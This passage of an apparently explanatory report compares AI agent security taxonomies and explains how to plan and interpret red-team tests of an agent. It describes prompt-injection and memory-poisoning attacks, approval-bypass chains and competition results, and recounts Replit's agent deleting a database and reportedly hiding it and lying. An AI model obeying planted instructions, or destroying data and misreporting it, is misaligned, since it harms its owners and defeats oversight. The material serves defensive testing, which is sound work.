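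The researchers then changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory before replying, and the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. A developer might well make the same change to improve the assistant. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. This was a small test of one design, but it shows that an agent can become easier to attack as it gets better at using its memory.

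Many of the red team's highest-impact attacks depended on first getting the system to disclose details about itself, and often the testers only had to ask. Session context contamination and gradual escalation were also highly effective. Detecting them requires analyzing the whole session, which most of the systems did not do.

### Frequencies without numbers

Microsoft reports these frequencies only in words. Approval bypass occurred at "very high frequency", and XPIA and memory poisoning at "high frequency". The post doesn't give the number of engagements, systems or attempts, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate or tell how much more often approval bypass worked than XPIA. The ranking may also partly reflect which attacks the testers tried most often.

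The post also doesn't show whether agents became safer during the year, or whether the results would apply to a company with different agents. Microsoft says that testing falsified some of its 2025 predictions but doesn't identify them. Knowing which predictions failed would have helped other teams decide which tests could wait. The findings do show that these kinds of attacks worked against deployed systems, which is enough reason not to rely on human approval alone.

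Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* cites figures from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, based on 90 days of monitoring customers' AI workloads on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Malicious links inserted through model and tool outputs made up 52% of observed attack activity, jailbreaks and other safety bypasses 16%, tool and agent abuse 12%, and identity and credential abuse 10%.

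These figures can't confirm the red team's ranking, because they measure activity rather than success and none of the four categories is approval bypass. But the same report supports one of the testers' observations. It calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk" because the system that needs supervision often decides when to request it.

Microsoft recommends that fixed rules, not the model, determine when an agent must ask for approval. It also recommends that the request list each part of a combined action separately and describe the actual tool calls instead of repeating the agent's own summary. Such detail would also help prevent an accidental failure in the 2025 list, in which an agent asks permission to send an email without saying who will receive it or what it contains.

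Breaking up actions could give people more to read and make them more likely to approve without thinking. Microsoft therefore also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage, and monitoring for unusual numbers of requests.

### A coverage matrix and a warning

Microsoft advises companies to add the seven categories to their red-team coverage matrix, a table of the attacks a team has tested on each system. It calls four of them mandatory for any agent that handles production data or is exposed to outside input: goal hijacking, visual attacks, session context contamination and capability disclosure. Later in the same post, it says red teams should treat all seven as mandatory.

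Bryan and colleagues said in 2025 that not every failure mode applies to every system, and Microsoft warns in the update that the taxonomy is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each category, a team should ask whether the failure could happen in its system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. A team whose bug-report agent never sees a screen, for example, could mark the visual attack "not applicable" and record the reason.

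The two pieces of advice are compatible if the matrix records the answers to those questions as well as whether somebody ran a test. Even then, a table with one row per category is poorly suited to the attacks that worked best, because a team could test disclosure, injection, memory poisoning and approval bypass separately, fill in all four rows, and never try them in sequence. Microsoft says that finding approval-bypass chains and session contamination requires testing the whole system through complete tasks, because testing the model alone won't reveal them.

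A filled row can also become outdated when developers change the agent, as the new system prompt did in the email experiment. The same red team has released RAMPART, which could help. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, developers write attack scenarios as tests, and RAMPART runs them automatically after every code change. It runs only the scenarios developers have written, so they still have to work out which combinations of failures their own agent makes possible.

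## OWASP, NIST and the translation between taxonomies

A company may test its agents against Microsoft's failure modes, buy software from a supplier that uses OWASP's list of agent risks, and have an auditor who prefers NIST's terms. To compare their results, the three need a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another.

### How OWASP chose ten risks

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, six days before Cisco launched its framework. OWASP (2025) reports more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and technology companies.

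*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, describes an "evidence-driven" process for choosing the ten that combined real incidents and exploits with expert views. The contributors also built on OWASP's earlier work, which includes a longer taxonomy of 17 threats. According to the vendor Fidelis Security, the ten are a quick introduction to that taxonomy and don't replace it. The selection wasn't based on a count of attacks, and OWASP's announcement doesn't explain how the contributors weighed an incident against an expert's opinion, so an outsider can't repeat it.

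The board of outside experts that reviewed the work included Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on adversarial AI; Hyrum Anderson of Cisco; and Peter Bryan of Microsoft's AI Red Team, who was first author on Microsoft's taxonomy. The mismatches between these schemes are therefore unlikely to come from teams not knowing each other's work.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident OWASP names |
|---|---|---|
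| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent gains or passes on authority it shouldn't have | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt, model or agent brings in harmful behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
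| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content distorts the agent's later work | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People believe misleading output and approve something harmful | None |
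| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose | Replit |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) insists that none of the risks is theoretical, but its examples don't fully support that claim. Four entries have no named incident. It also describes the Amazon Q case as an agent using legitimate tools destructively, although AWS found that the malicious code never ran.

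### Goal hijack, supply chain and rogue agents

Sotiropoulos defines goal hijack as an agent being "steered toward someone else's objectives". His example is a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction. When the employee later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, Copilot compiles earlier messages and attachments and sends them outside the company, without the employee having to click on anything. Sotiropoulos's definition covers both blunt instructions to drop the task and instructions that look like part of it, whereas Microsoft's goal hijacking category covers only the disguised kind.

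The supply-chain entry focuses on what an agent loads at runtime, such as tools, prompts, MCP connections and other agents. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent uses an MCP tool that lists code repositories on GitHub. An attacker crafts metadata that makes the tool return text suggesting further actions. The agent treats the text as guidance and leaks data or deletes a repository with its own credentials. This can happen even if the supplier did nothing wrong and nobody tampered with the tool. Many analysts would call this an indirect prompt injection and classify it under goal hijack.

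Rogue Agents is the broadest of the three entries because it includes agents with and without an attacker behind them. Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections, gradual drift and compromised components as possible causes. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's guide, explains that the entry covers how an agent behaves after it has diverged from its purpose, not how an intruder got in. If a poisoned package turned an agent against its owner, the package would belong under ASI04 and the agent's later conduct under ASI10. PointGuard AI lists operational sabotage as one consequence, but none of the ten entries is specifically about sabotage.

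OWASP uses the Replit database deletion as its example of a rogue agent. Sotiropoulos says the agent hallucinated a maintenance task for itself, and cites Replit's chief executive as saying that it then hid the deletion and lied. Cisco labels the incident Excessive Agency, a classification that depends on whether an outside instruction redirected the agent. An analyst using OWASP's list doesn't have to answer that question, which helps when the evidence is poor but leaves less information in the record.

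### What a ranked list leaves out

OWASP's AIVSS project, a system for scoring the severity of agent vulnerabilities, has its own list of ten core risks, explicitly ranked by severity based on expert assessments. Tool misuse is first, supply-chain risk is eighth, and goal and instruction manipulation is last. This order is very different from that of ASI01 to ASI10, which readers may take as a ranking of danger with goal hijacking at the top and rogue agents at the bottom.

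The two lists may be compatible. AIVSS includes under tool misuse some attacks that manipulate an agent's logic so that it uses a harmless tool for a harmful purpose, and the Top 10 could put these under goal hijack. OWASP says it repeats material across the AIVSS entries intentionally, because the risks overlap and reinforce one another. But a manager who funded defences in ranked order would spend the money quite differently depending on which list they used.

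The ranking also doesn't show how much more serious one risk is than the next; the first might be ten times as serious as the second or almost equal to it. The order is the same for every system, although forged messages between agents pose little risk to a bug-report agent that works alone. The second half of the AIVSS document addresses this problem by scoring individual vulnerabilities. It starts from CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, and adjusts for ten factors that can make a flaw more serious in an agent.

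The limit of ten entries also leaves out some risks, such as agents whose actions nobody can trace, which have an entry in AIVSS. A vendor with one test per entry can claim complete coverage of the Top 10 after ten tests, while ten tests would cover about a tenth of the techniques in ATLAS. OWASP (2025) claims less for the list, describing it as a "clear starting point".

The category names have also changed. Sotiropoulos's slides use "Agent Goal Hijack" on one page and "Agent Behavior Hijack" on another, and both "Poisoning" and "Injection" for ASI06. An attacker can change an agent's behaviour without changing its goal, so anyone who matches categories by name could get different matches depending on the page they use.

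### NIST's aims, access and stages

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also known by its number, AI 100-2, classifies each attack in several ways at once. One of them is the attacker's aim:

- Availability: stopping the system from working for its users.
- Integrity: making it produce wrong results, or results that suit the attacker.
- Privacy: obtaining information that should stay confidential, such as training data.
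- Misuse: getting around the restrictions on what a generative model will do.

NIST also considers what the attacker knows and can control, and the stage at which the attack happens. An attacker who can alter training data acts before the model is deployed, while one who can only send it messages has to wait until afterward.

Three hostile bug reports could contain hidden instructions with different aims. One could attack availability by making the agent repeat the same test forever, another could attack integrity by making it introduce a fault, and a third could attack privacy by making it paste a credentials file into a public comment. The attacker's access and the stage of the attack are the same in all three, since the attacker controls text that a deployed agent reads. Cisco's taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under a single parent objective, so the analyst has to record the aim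 some other way.

However, the four aims are coarse for agents. If an attacker deletes a database, the attack could fall under availability, because users lose access to the data, or integrity, because the data is no longer what it should be. NIST also wrote the taxonomy for attacks, so an agent that deletes a database on its own initiative has no obvious place in it.

A December 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar doesn't show that NIST has since filled this gap. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises NIST's "AI safety playbook" for leaving victims exposed, which is a separate matter from classifying attacks. The phrase "rogue AI agents" in its title isn't evidence of a new category in AI 100-2.

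NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a workshop presentation, proposes two sets of guidance on responding to AI incidents. One would update existing practice for cyberattacks on AI systems, and the other would cover misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. Cisco and OWASP, by contrast, list attacks and malfunctions together.

There is demand for the second strand. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and other groups told NIST about agent security. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the current definitions of an incident in US federal security law and NIST's response guide don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Replit's agent, for example, already had access to the database it deleted.

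### A crosswalk for three attacks

The table below compares each scheme with general definitions of goal hijacking (redirecting an agent to an attacker's goal), sabotage (deliberately corrupting its work or data) and supply-chain compromise (tampering with a component from an outside source). An exact match covers the same attacks as the definition, a broader one also covers others, and a narrower one covers only some of them. "Absent" means the scheme has no dedicated entry for the attack, although an analyst can usually record parts of it under other entries.

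| Taxonomy | Goal hijacking | Sabotage | Supply-chain compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Absent: analysts record the injection and later steps separately | Narrower: data destruction, eroded model integrity | Exact: AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Cisco | Broader: has included jailbreaks since 2026 | Narrower: no technique for deleting files | Broader: includes SQL injection |
| Microsoft | Narrower: only instructions that look like part of the task | Absent: spread over several failure modes | Narrower: only natural-language instructions |
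| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Exact: ASI01 | Absent: ASI06 and ASI10 are nearest | Broader: includes hostile text that arrives through a sound tool |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Absent: the aim depends on what the hijacked agent does | Broader: integrity violations | Narrower: mainly poisoned data and models |

Only two of the 15 matches are exact, and several of the others are debatable. For example, Cisco's sabotage objective omits deletion but includes the theft of access tokens, so it is both narrower and broader than the definition. A crosswalk with only four kinds of match forces a choice when categories partly overlap like this.

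Sabotage is the hardest of the three to translate because the word describes a purpose. A record under ASI06 shows that someone poisoned an agent's memory but not why, so an analyst who moves it to Cisco's sabotage objective has to add a motive. Moving a record from Cisco to NIST is easier, because most sabotage would count as an integrity violation. But that category would also cover many other attacks, so nobody could reverse the step without going back to the incident.

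Goal hijacking presents the opposite difficulty in NIST's scheme. The attacks in the three bug reports above all hijack the agent, but each has a different aim. A company that knew only the aims could not tell that all three attacks used the same weakness.

Even when categories match exactly across taxonomies, two analysts may classify the same incident differently. The prompt in the Amazon Q extension would have given an agent the attacker's goal, which fits ASI01 (goal hijacking), but OWASP uses the incident to illustrate tool misuse. Both entries describe part of the attack.

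### Enablers and outcomes

Academic researchers have met the same problem when trying to organise the literature. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", lists seven attacker goals and sorts them by their place in an attack. Enablers give the attacker more power, and outcomes cause the final harm:

| Role | Goals |
|---|---|
| Enabler | Privilege escalation, persistence, supply-chain compromise |
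| Outcome | Data theft, resource abuse, fraud |
| Either | Integrity subversion, which means causing incorrect or forbidden outputs or actions |

Supply-chain compromise is called an enabler because attackers usually tamper with a package to reach passwords or money. This label is a useful correction to Cisco's list, which places supply-chain compromise beside data theft as if both were ultimate goals.

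However, the division between outcomes and enablers depends on where the analyst stops tracing the attack. The unauthorised release was an outcome for Cline but an enabler of any attack on the developers who installed it, so anyone using these terms in an incident report should specify whose systems they are describing.

Dehghantanha also uses "supply chain" for three things: a goal, a type of attacker who compromises components that an agent relies on, and a vector, the route through those components. All three uses are reasonable, but a crosswalk based on wording alone could match a type of attacker in one scheme with a method in another.

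This survey classifies goal hijacking as an effect of corrupted memory or a confused conversation history, not as one of the seven goals. The agent takes on an attacker's directives over several turns. OWASP's ASI01, by contrast, includes cases where a single email redirects an agent once.

Dehghantanha's survey maps its threats to ATLAS and to OWASP's older Top 10 for language-model applications, and describes the matches as "conceptual rather than one-to-one". The older OWASP list has no dedicated category for agent memory, so attacks on memory are classed as prompt injection and as data and model poisoning. Those two labels alone don't show that memory was involved. Dehghantanha finds no direct equivalent in ATLAS for the spread of an attack from agent to agent.

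### Two coders and 367 records

Written rules can reduce such disagreements. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 186 candidate sources published up to July 2026 and kept 98. They sorted the attacks in those 98 sources into eight classes by "decisive causal mechanism", the part without which the attack would be a different one. They gave each attack one class and recorded its objective, impact and other features in separate fields.

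The rules settle many borderline cases. If an agent mistakes outside text for an instruction, the attack counts as prompt injection. If the attacker manipulates how the agent selects goals or plans its work, the attack counts as goal, task and planning manipulation. Poisoned memory gets its own class only when the attack couldn't work without it. An attack through a skill or package counts as supply-chain compromise only when that component is essential to the attack.

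Under these rules, OWASP's single goal-hijack entry splits into two classes. The email to Copilot is a prompt injection. A bug report whose plausible checklist ends in a harmful step fits planning manipulation better, because Truong-Le and colleagues include in that class attacks whose steps each look valid but together produce a malicious result. Microsoft's goal hijacking is close to planning manipulation. Sabotage is recorded under objective or impact rather than as a class. Replit's deleted database would not appear, since the researchers excluded ordinary model errors.

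Some attacks remain hard to classify. Truong-Le and colleagues put a poisoned MCP tool description in the class for tool and MCP attacks, because the attacker manipulates the interface that the agent uses to pick a tool. But if the attacker planted the text by breaking into the tool's supplier, the third-party component also seems essential, and someone has to judge which mechanism was decisive.

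To measure consistency, two coders worked independently before a resolver settled their differences. They chose the same class for 125 of the 159 attacks that both had found and classified (78.62%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.75, a good result for eight classes with such close boundaries.

That figure leaves out the larger disagreement, which was about what counted as an attack. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251. Only 164 of their 367 distinct records appeared in both sets, and only 34% of the 367 were both shared and given the same class. If a paper described a poisoned web page and a poisoned email, one coder could enter two attacks where the other entered one. Under the rules, a difference in wording or in the model under attack doesn't make a new attack, but a difference in how the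 attack enters or what activates it can. Truong-Le and colleagues state that their agreement figures don't cover these decisions.

The final dataset of 284 attacks is more consistent than the coders' first drafts because the resolver applied the rules throughout, but another team might not arrive at the same 284. The coders were also researchers with a codebook and time to consult the original papers, while an analyst in the middle of an incident usually has neither a full account of the attack nor a colleague coding it independently.

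### One incident under two headings

If one newsletter reports a rogue agent at Replit and another reports excessive agency there, a reader who collects incidents from both could easily count the same incident twice. The mistake is obvious for a famous incident, but much harder to notice when companies report anonymously.

Removing duplicates doesn't make the counts safe to add. Suppose one company uses Microsoft's taxonomy and records 10 goal hijackings, while another uses Cisco's and records 40, with no incident in common. The sum is 50, but the two companies counted different things. Microsoft's category is narrower than OWASP's ASI01, so the first company had at least 10 attacks that would fit ASI01 and may have filed others under prompt injection. Cisco's category is broader, so the second company had at most 40, since some of those it recorded may have been jailbreaks. Together the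 companies had at least 10 attacks that would fit ASI01, and no upper limit can be determined from the counts.

Which threat leads the literature also depends on whether one counts attacks or papers. In the data from Truong-Le and colleagues, tool and MCP attacks form the largest class, with 70 of the 284 attacks. Prompt injection accounts for only 57 attacks but appears in 38 of the 98 papers, more than any other class. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that neither count measures how often attackers use these methods against real systems.

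### What a crosswalk can still do

Crosswalks are still useful because most people who consult one want to know where to look in an unfamiliar taxonomy, and an approximate match is enough for that. A supplier whose customer asks about ASI04 can go to Cisco's supply-chain objective and find relevant tests, even though the two categories don't overlap completely.

The supplier can then use the match type to judge how much to trust the result. If a customer's category is broader, every incident in the supplier's category also belongs in the customer's, and the supplier can relabel its records automatically. If the customer's category is narrower, someone has to examine each incident. If the customer has no matching category, the supplier should send a description instead of forcing a label. Even the awkward count above gives a minimum of 10, which is more informative than the total of 50 alone.

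This works only if the crosswalk includes the match types. A table that puts Microsoft's goal hijacking beside Cisco's Goal Hijacking without a match type would encourage readers to do the addition that fails. The direction of each match matters too, because "broader" becomes "narrower" when someone reads the table from the other side.

OWASP treats mapping between taxonomies as part of its work. Sotiropoulos says one aim of the agentic list is to connect it to other standards, and OWASP published a crosswalk between AIVSS and the AIUC-1 standard alongside AIVSS version 0.8. Crosswalks need updating when either taxonomy changes. When Cisco moved jailbreaks into Goal Hijacking, the meaning of a match with that category changed, even if the other taxonomy had stayed the same. A crosswalk should therefore give the version of both taxonomies.

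Better records would make translation between taxonomies less important. Truong-Le and colleagues propose that attack reports separately describe the mechanism, the point of entry, the event that activated the attack, the attacker's objective and the damage. An analyst could then derive a label for any taxonomy from the same facts. A record of the Amazon Q attack would list the tampered extension, the malicious prompt and the intended deletion, and nobody would have to decide in advance which was most important. Such records would take longer to write, and investigators often lack some of the facts.

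Shared identifiers would help with duplicates. The Technology Policy Institute says that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a database of AI vulnerabilities similar to CVE, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. If two reports cited the same number, readers would at least know that both described the same flaw, even if the reports classified it differently.

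## Planning tests for one agent from a taxonomy

A company can use a crosswalk to find the right entries in a taxonomy, but it still has to turn those entries into tests of a particular agent. Before launching the bug-report agent, the company wants to know which attacks it has tried, which of those worked and which remain untested.

### Twelve cells

The team starts by listing the agent's assets, the things an attacker could steal or damage. These are the source code, a credentials file, a token that can publish releases, the agent's memory and the software that customers install. The team then lists everything the model reads, since an attacker could put instructions in any of it. This agent has four entry points:

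- User messages, which are tasks and comments from the company's developers.
- Retrieved content, such as bug reports, source files and web pages.
- Tool descriptions, which come with the agent's MCP tools.
- Memory, which holds notes from earlier sessions.

Next, the team chooses objectives from a taxonomy. The first version of Cisco's taxonomy has 19, and pairing each with four entry points would make 76 combinations. Few teams could test that many properly, so the team picks the three objectives that most threaten its assets: goal hijacking, sabotage and supply-chain compromise.

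The team has to narrow these terms before using them in this matrix, where rows are what the attacker wants and columns are how the attack gets in. A tampered tool description is itself a supply-chain compromise, so without narrower terms the same attack could appear as both a row and a column. The supply-chain row therefore covers only attempts to get unapproved code into the company's own releases. Goal hijacking means that the agent does a different job for the attacker, such as collecting credentials. Sabotage means that the agent works on the assigned bug but produces a harmful fix.

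Three objectives and four entry points make 12 cells. In the cell for supply-chain compromise through retrieved content, a tester might recommend a look-alike package in a bug report. In the cell for goal hijacking through memory, the tester might plant an instruction to send the agent's settings file to an outside address at the start of every session.

### When a test counts as a failure

Suppose the agent reads the bug report and replies that it will install the look-alike package, but never does. One tester might call this a successful attack and another might not. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, distinguish three levels of success that researchers often report under the same name:

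- Model compromise changes the model's response. Here, the agent says it will install the package.
- Agent compromise changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. Here, the agent adds the package to its proposed change.
- System impact is a verified harmful change. Here, the package ends up in a release.

The company could set its conditions at the second level:

| Objective | The agent fails if it | How the tester checks |
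|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Opens the credentials file or contacts an address unrelated to the bug | Fake credentials and a log of network requests |
| Sabotage | Proposes a fix with the fault the attacker wanted | Extra software tests that the agent can't see or edit |
| Supply-chain compromise | Proposes a package or build step that isn't on the approved list | Automatic comparison with the list |

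If the test's failure condition were system impact, the agent would pass whenever the human reviewer caught the bad package. Microsoft's testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, so it is safer to judge the agent first and record the reviewer's decision separately.

Each cell also needs a run of the same task without an attack. An agent that refused to read bug reports would resist every attack hidden in them, but it would be useless. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting how well a defended agent does its legitimate work, along with drawbacks such as delays and human intervention.

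### Running the tests and keeping records

The testers use a copy of the agent with fake credentials and no access to real systems. They restore the same files and memory before every attempt. Otherwise, a note the agent saved during the third attempt could cause the fourth to succeed, and the testers would attribute the success to the wrong attack.

Baek and colleagues say that for others to repeat a test, its record should include the model's version and settings, the prompts, the tool versions, the agent's permissions, the initial state of its memory and environment, and a trace of its actions. The team should add the date and the version of the taxonomy. For example, a record might say that on 5 October 2026 the testers made 300 attempts at supply-chain compromise through bug reports, using Cisco's version 2 definitions and an agent with empty memory that could edit files but not publish.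 It would also give the model and tool versions. If a developer later changes the model or gives the agent permission to publish, the team can see that the result is out of date.

Suppose the first round of testing produces these results, with the number of successful attacks given first:

| | User message | Retrieved content | Tool description | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | 0 of 20 | 6 of 300 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
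| Sabotage | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Supply-chain compromise | 0 of 20 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 20 | Not tested |

### Behind a coverage of 75%

The team has tested nine of the 12 cells, so its coverage is 75%. Coverage would be the same if the agent had failed every test, and it doesn't account for the six times attackers have already hijacked the agent through bug reports.

The gaps are concentrated in memory and sabotage. The team has tested only one of the three memory cells and half of the sabotage row. Nobody at the company has tried to spoil the agent's work by planting false notes, as an attacker might.

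The percentage also depends on how finely the team divides the columns. Suppose all the tests of retrieved content used bug reports. If the team split that column into three, for bug reports, source files and web pages, the matrix would have 18 cells and the same nine tests would cover 50% of them. The team could also reach 100% without running another test by marking the three empty cells in the original matrix "not applicable". Following Microsoft's advice to record a reason for such decisions makes this harder to do dishonestly.

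As with Microsoft's coverage matrix, testing each cell separately can miss an attack that combines several steps. For example, if the memory tests always begin with a note the tester planted by hand, the team won't find out whether a bug report can cause the agent to save one. A manager approving the launch would learn much more from the matrix than from the 75%.

### The arithmetic of a tested cell

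Seven cells have no successes in 20 attempts, which is weaker evidence than it looks. If an attack has probability p of working each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
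|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true success rate were above 13.9%, the chance of 20 attempts all failing would be less than 5%. A lower rate could easily go undetected. For larger numbers of attempts, this upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so reducing it to a tenth takes about ten times as many attempts.

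An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing in all 20 of the team's attempts. A real attacker may try more often, since anyone can file 50 bug reports. In 50 attempts, the same attack has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once.

In the cell with six successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is only about 4%. The team therefore has better evidence of a low success rate there than in the seven cells with no successes in 20 attempts, even though the cell looks like the worst in the matrix. The team still has to fix the weakness, because it now knows of attacks that work.

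These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Twenty rewordings of one trick don't meet that assumption well, since they may all fail for the same reason. Even if the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to the kind of attack the team tried and the version of the agent it tested.

An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions. The attacker reads the agent's replies, drops the approaches that fail and refines those that nearly work, so later attempts depend on earlier ones and become more likely to succeed. The attacker can also invent a method the team did not test, and failures with old methods, however many, do not limit the success rate of a new one.

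### New attacks on the same model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment from early 2025 that shows how much a new method can change the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to test agents built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

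The researchers used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messages and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task but encounters data containing instructions to do something else. The red team developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks, then tried them on held-back office tasks it had not seen, so it could not have tailored the attacks to them. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

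The experiment shows that a model can look fairly safe against a published set of attacks and still do very badly against people trying to break that particular model. The 81% figure is not an estimate for current agents, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date.

CAISI also looked at five of the malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a ransom attack in which the agent emailed the user's five largest files to an outsider, deleted the originals and demanded money. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely by task. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was likely to succeed and very damaging. CAISI warns that a task with a low success rate may still deserve attention if the damage would be severe, which is a good reason to record severity in each cell.

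When the researchers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed almost every time. The 80% figure suggests that some attacks failed nearly every time while others worked often. A company that put the average into the formulas above would get misleading results, and should count each attack's successes separately.

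### More than 250,000 attempts

Newer models did better in a large competition run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2%). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

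The competition had 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. In one, the agent had to fix a bug while planted text contained instructions to insert a backdoor. Participants wrote the text for a place an attacker could plausibly control, such as a code comment or configuration file. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without the user noticing it from the final reply.

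The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For coding agents it was 2.51%. At that rate, a company that made 20 independent attempts would have a 60% chance of seeing them all fail.

A model with a low rate could still have many weaknesses. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

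The rates also count the failed attempts made before finding an attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who already has a working attack is therefore much more dangerous than a rate of 0.5% suggests.

The choice of failure condition also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other conditions, such as hiding the attack. A company worried about deleted files would count the full 16%, since the files are gone whether or not the user notices. The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants asked for a formal judgement on only 67,634 of their attempts, and the 8,648 successes are 12.8% of those.

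Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less, which is a fair reason not to treat the rates as forecasts. But "upper bound" is too strong, because CAISI's earlier experiment shows that a better attack can push the rate far above what previous attacks achieved.

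For a company choosing test material, the most useful finding may be that attacks that have beaten a robust model are a harder test than those that have only beaten weak ones. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers published the scenarios but kept most of the attack texts private, so a company that reuses the scenarios has to write many of its own attacks.

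The company will also need to repeat its tests as models and attacks change. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI company Reflection's model, lists further rounds up to August 2026.

### Taxonomy tags in test tools

Open-source tools provide many ready-made attacks and tag them with taxonomy entries. One is garak, a scanner from NVIDIA whose attack modules are called probes. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, developers write the tags into each probe's code. One probe checks whether a model will output the signature of EICAR, a harmless file for testing antivirus software. It has two tags, one for information leaks and one for adversarial examples. Another probe, for bullying, has tags from two taxonomies.

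Giving a test multiple tags avoids forcing it into one category. However, one test can then fill several squares in a coverage map, so a company that counts the filled squares may think it has run more tests than it has.

According to NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak*, users can run only the probes whose tags start with a given code, such as "owasp:llm01", the first entry in OWASP's older list for language-model applications. They can also group the report by taxonomy and choose how many responses to collect for each prompt. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* set this number to five. If an attack prompt fails all five times, the upper bound on its success rate is still 45%.

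By default, garak calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. A simple bootstrap gives no useful interval for a cell with no successes, because every sample from 20 failures contains only failures. The team should use the earlier formula for such cells.

For another tool, promptfoo, *Architecture* describes plugins, which generate attacks for a particular type of vulnerability, and strategies, which determine how to deliver them. A plugin is similar to a row in the company's matrix, while a strategy is closer to a technique than to an entry point because it concerns the form of the attack.

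Promptfoo's guide *MITRE ATLAS* gives each ATLAS tactic an identifier, such as "mitre:atlas:exfiltration", and links it to a set of checks. But a result labelled only with a tactic doesn't show which of its techniques the tool tried. Promptfoo also accepts an older name for the AI Attack Staging tactic, so existing test files keep working. It can arrange its reports by framework, including OWASP's agent list and the EU AI Act, and includes every supported framework unless the user selects specific ones. A company can get a report that refers to many frameworks without running a separate set of tests for each.

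PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, attaches harm categories to its sample prompts and lets testers add labels of their own. A team could use these labels to record the row, column and taxonomy version of each cell.

Tags help a team find relevant attacks, but the tool's developers decided what each tag means in practice. A probe that examines only a model's text can detect, at most, model compromise. To find out whether the bug-report agent would add a malicious package, the team has to connect the attack to the agent's real tools and check the resulting files.

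### What researchers have left untested

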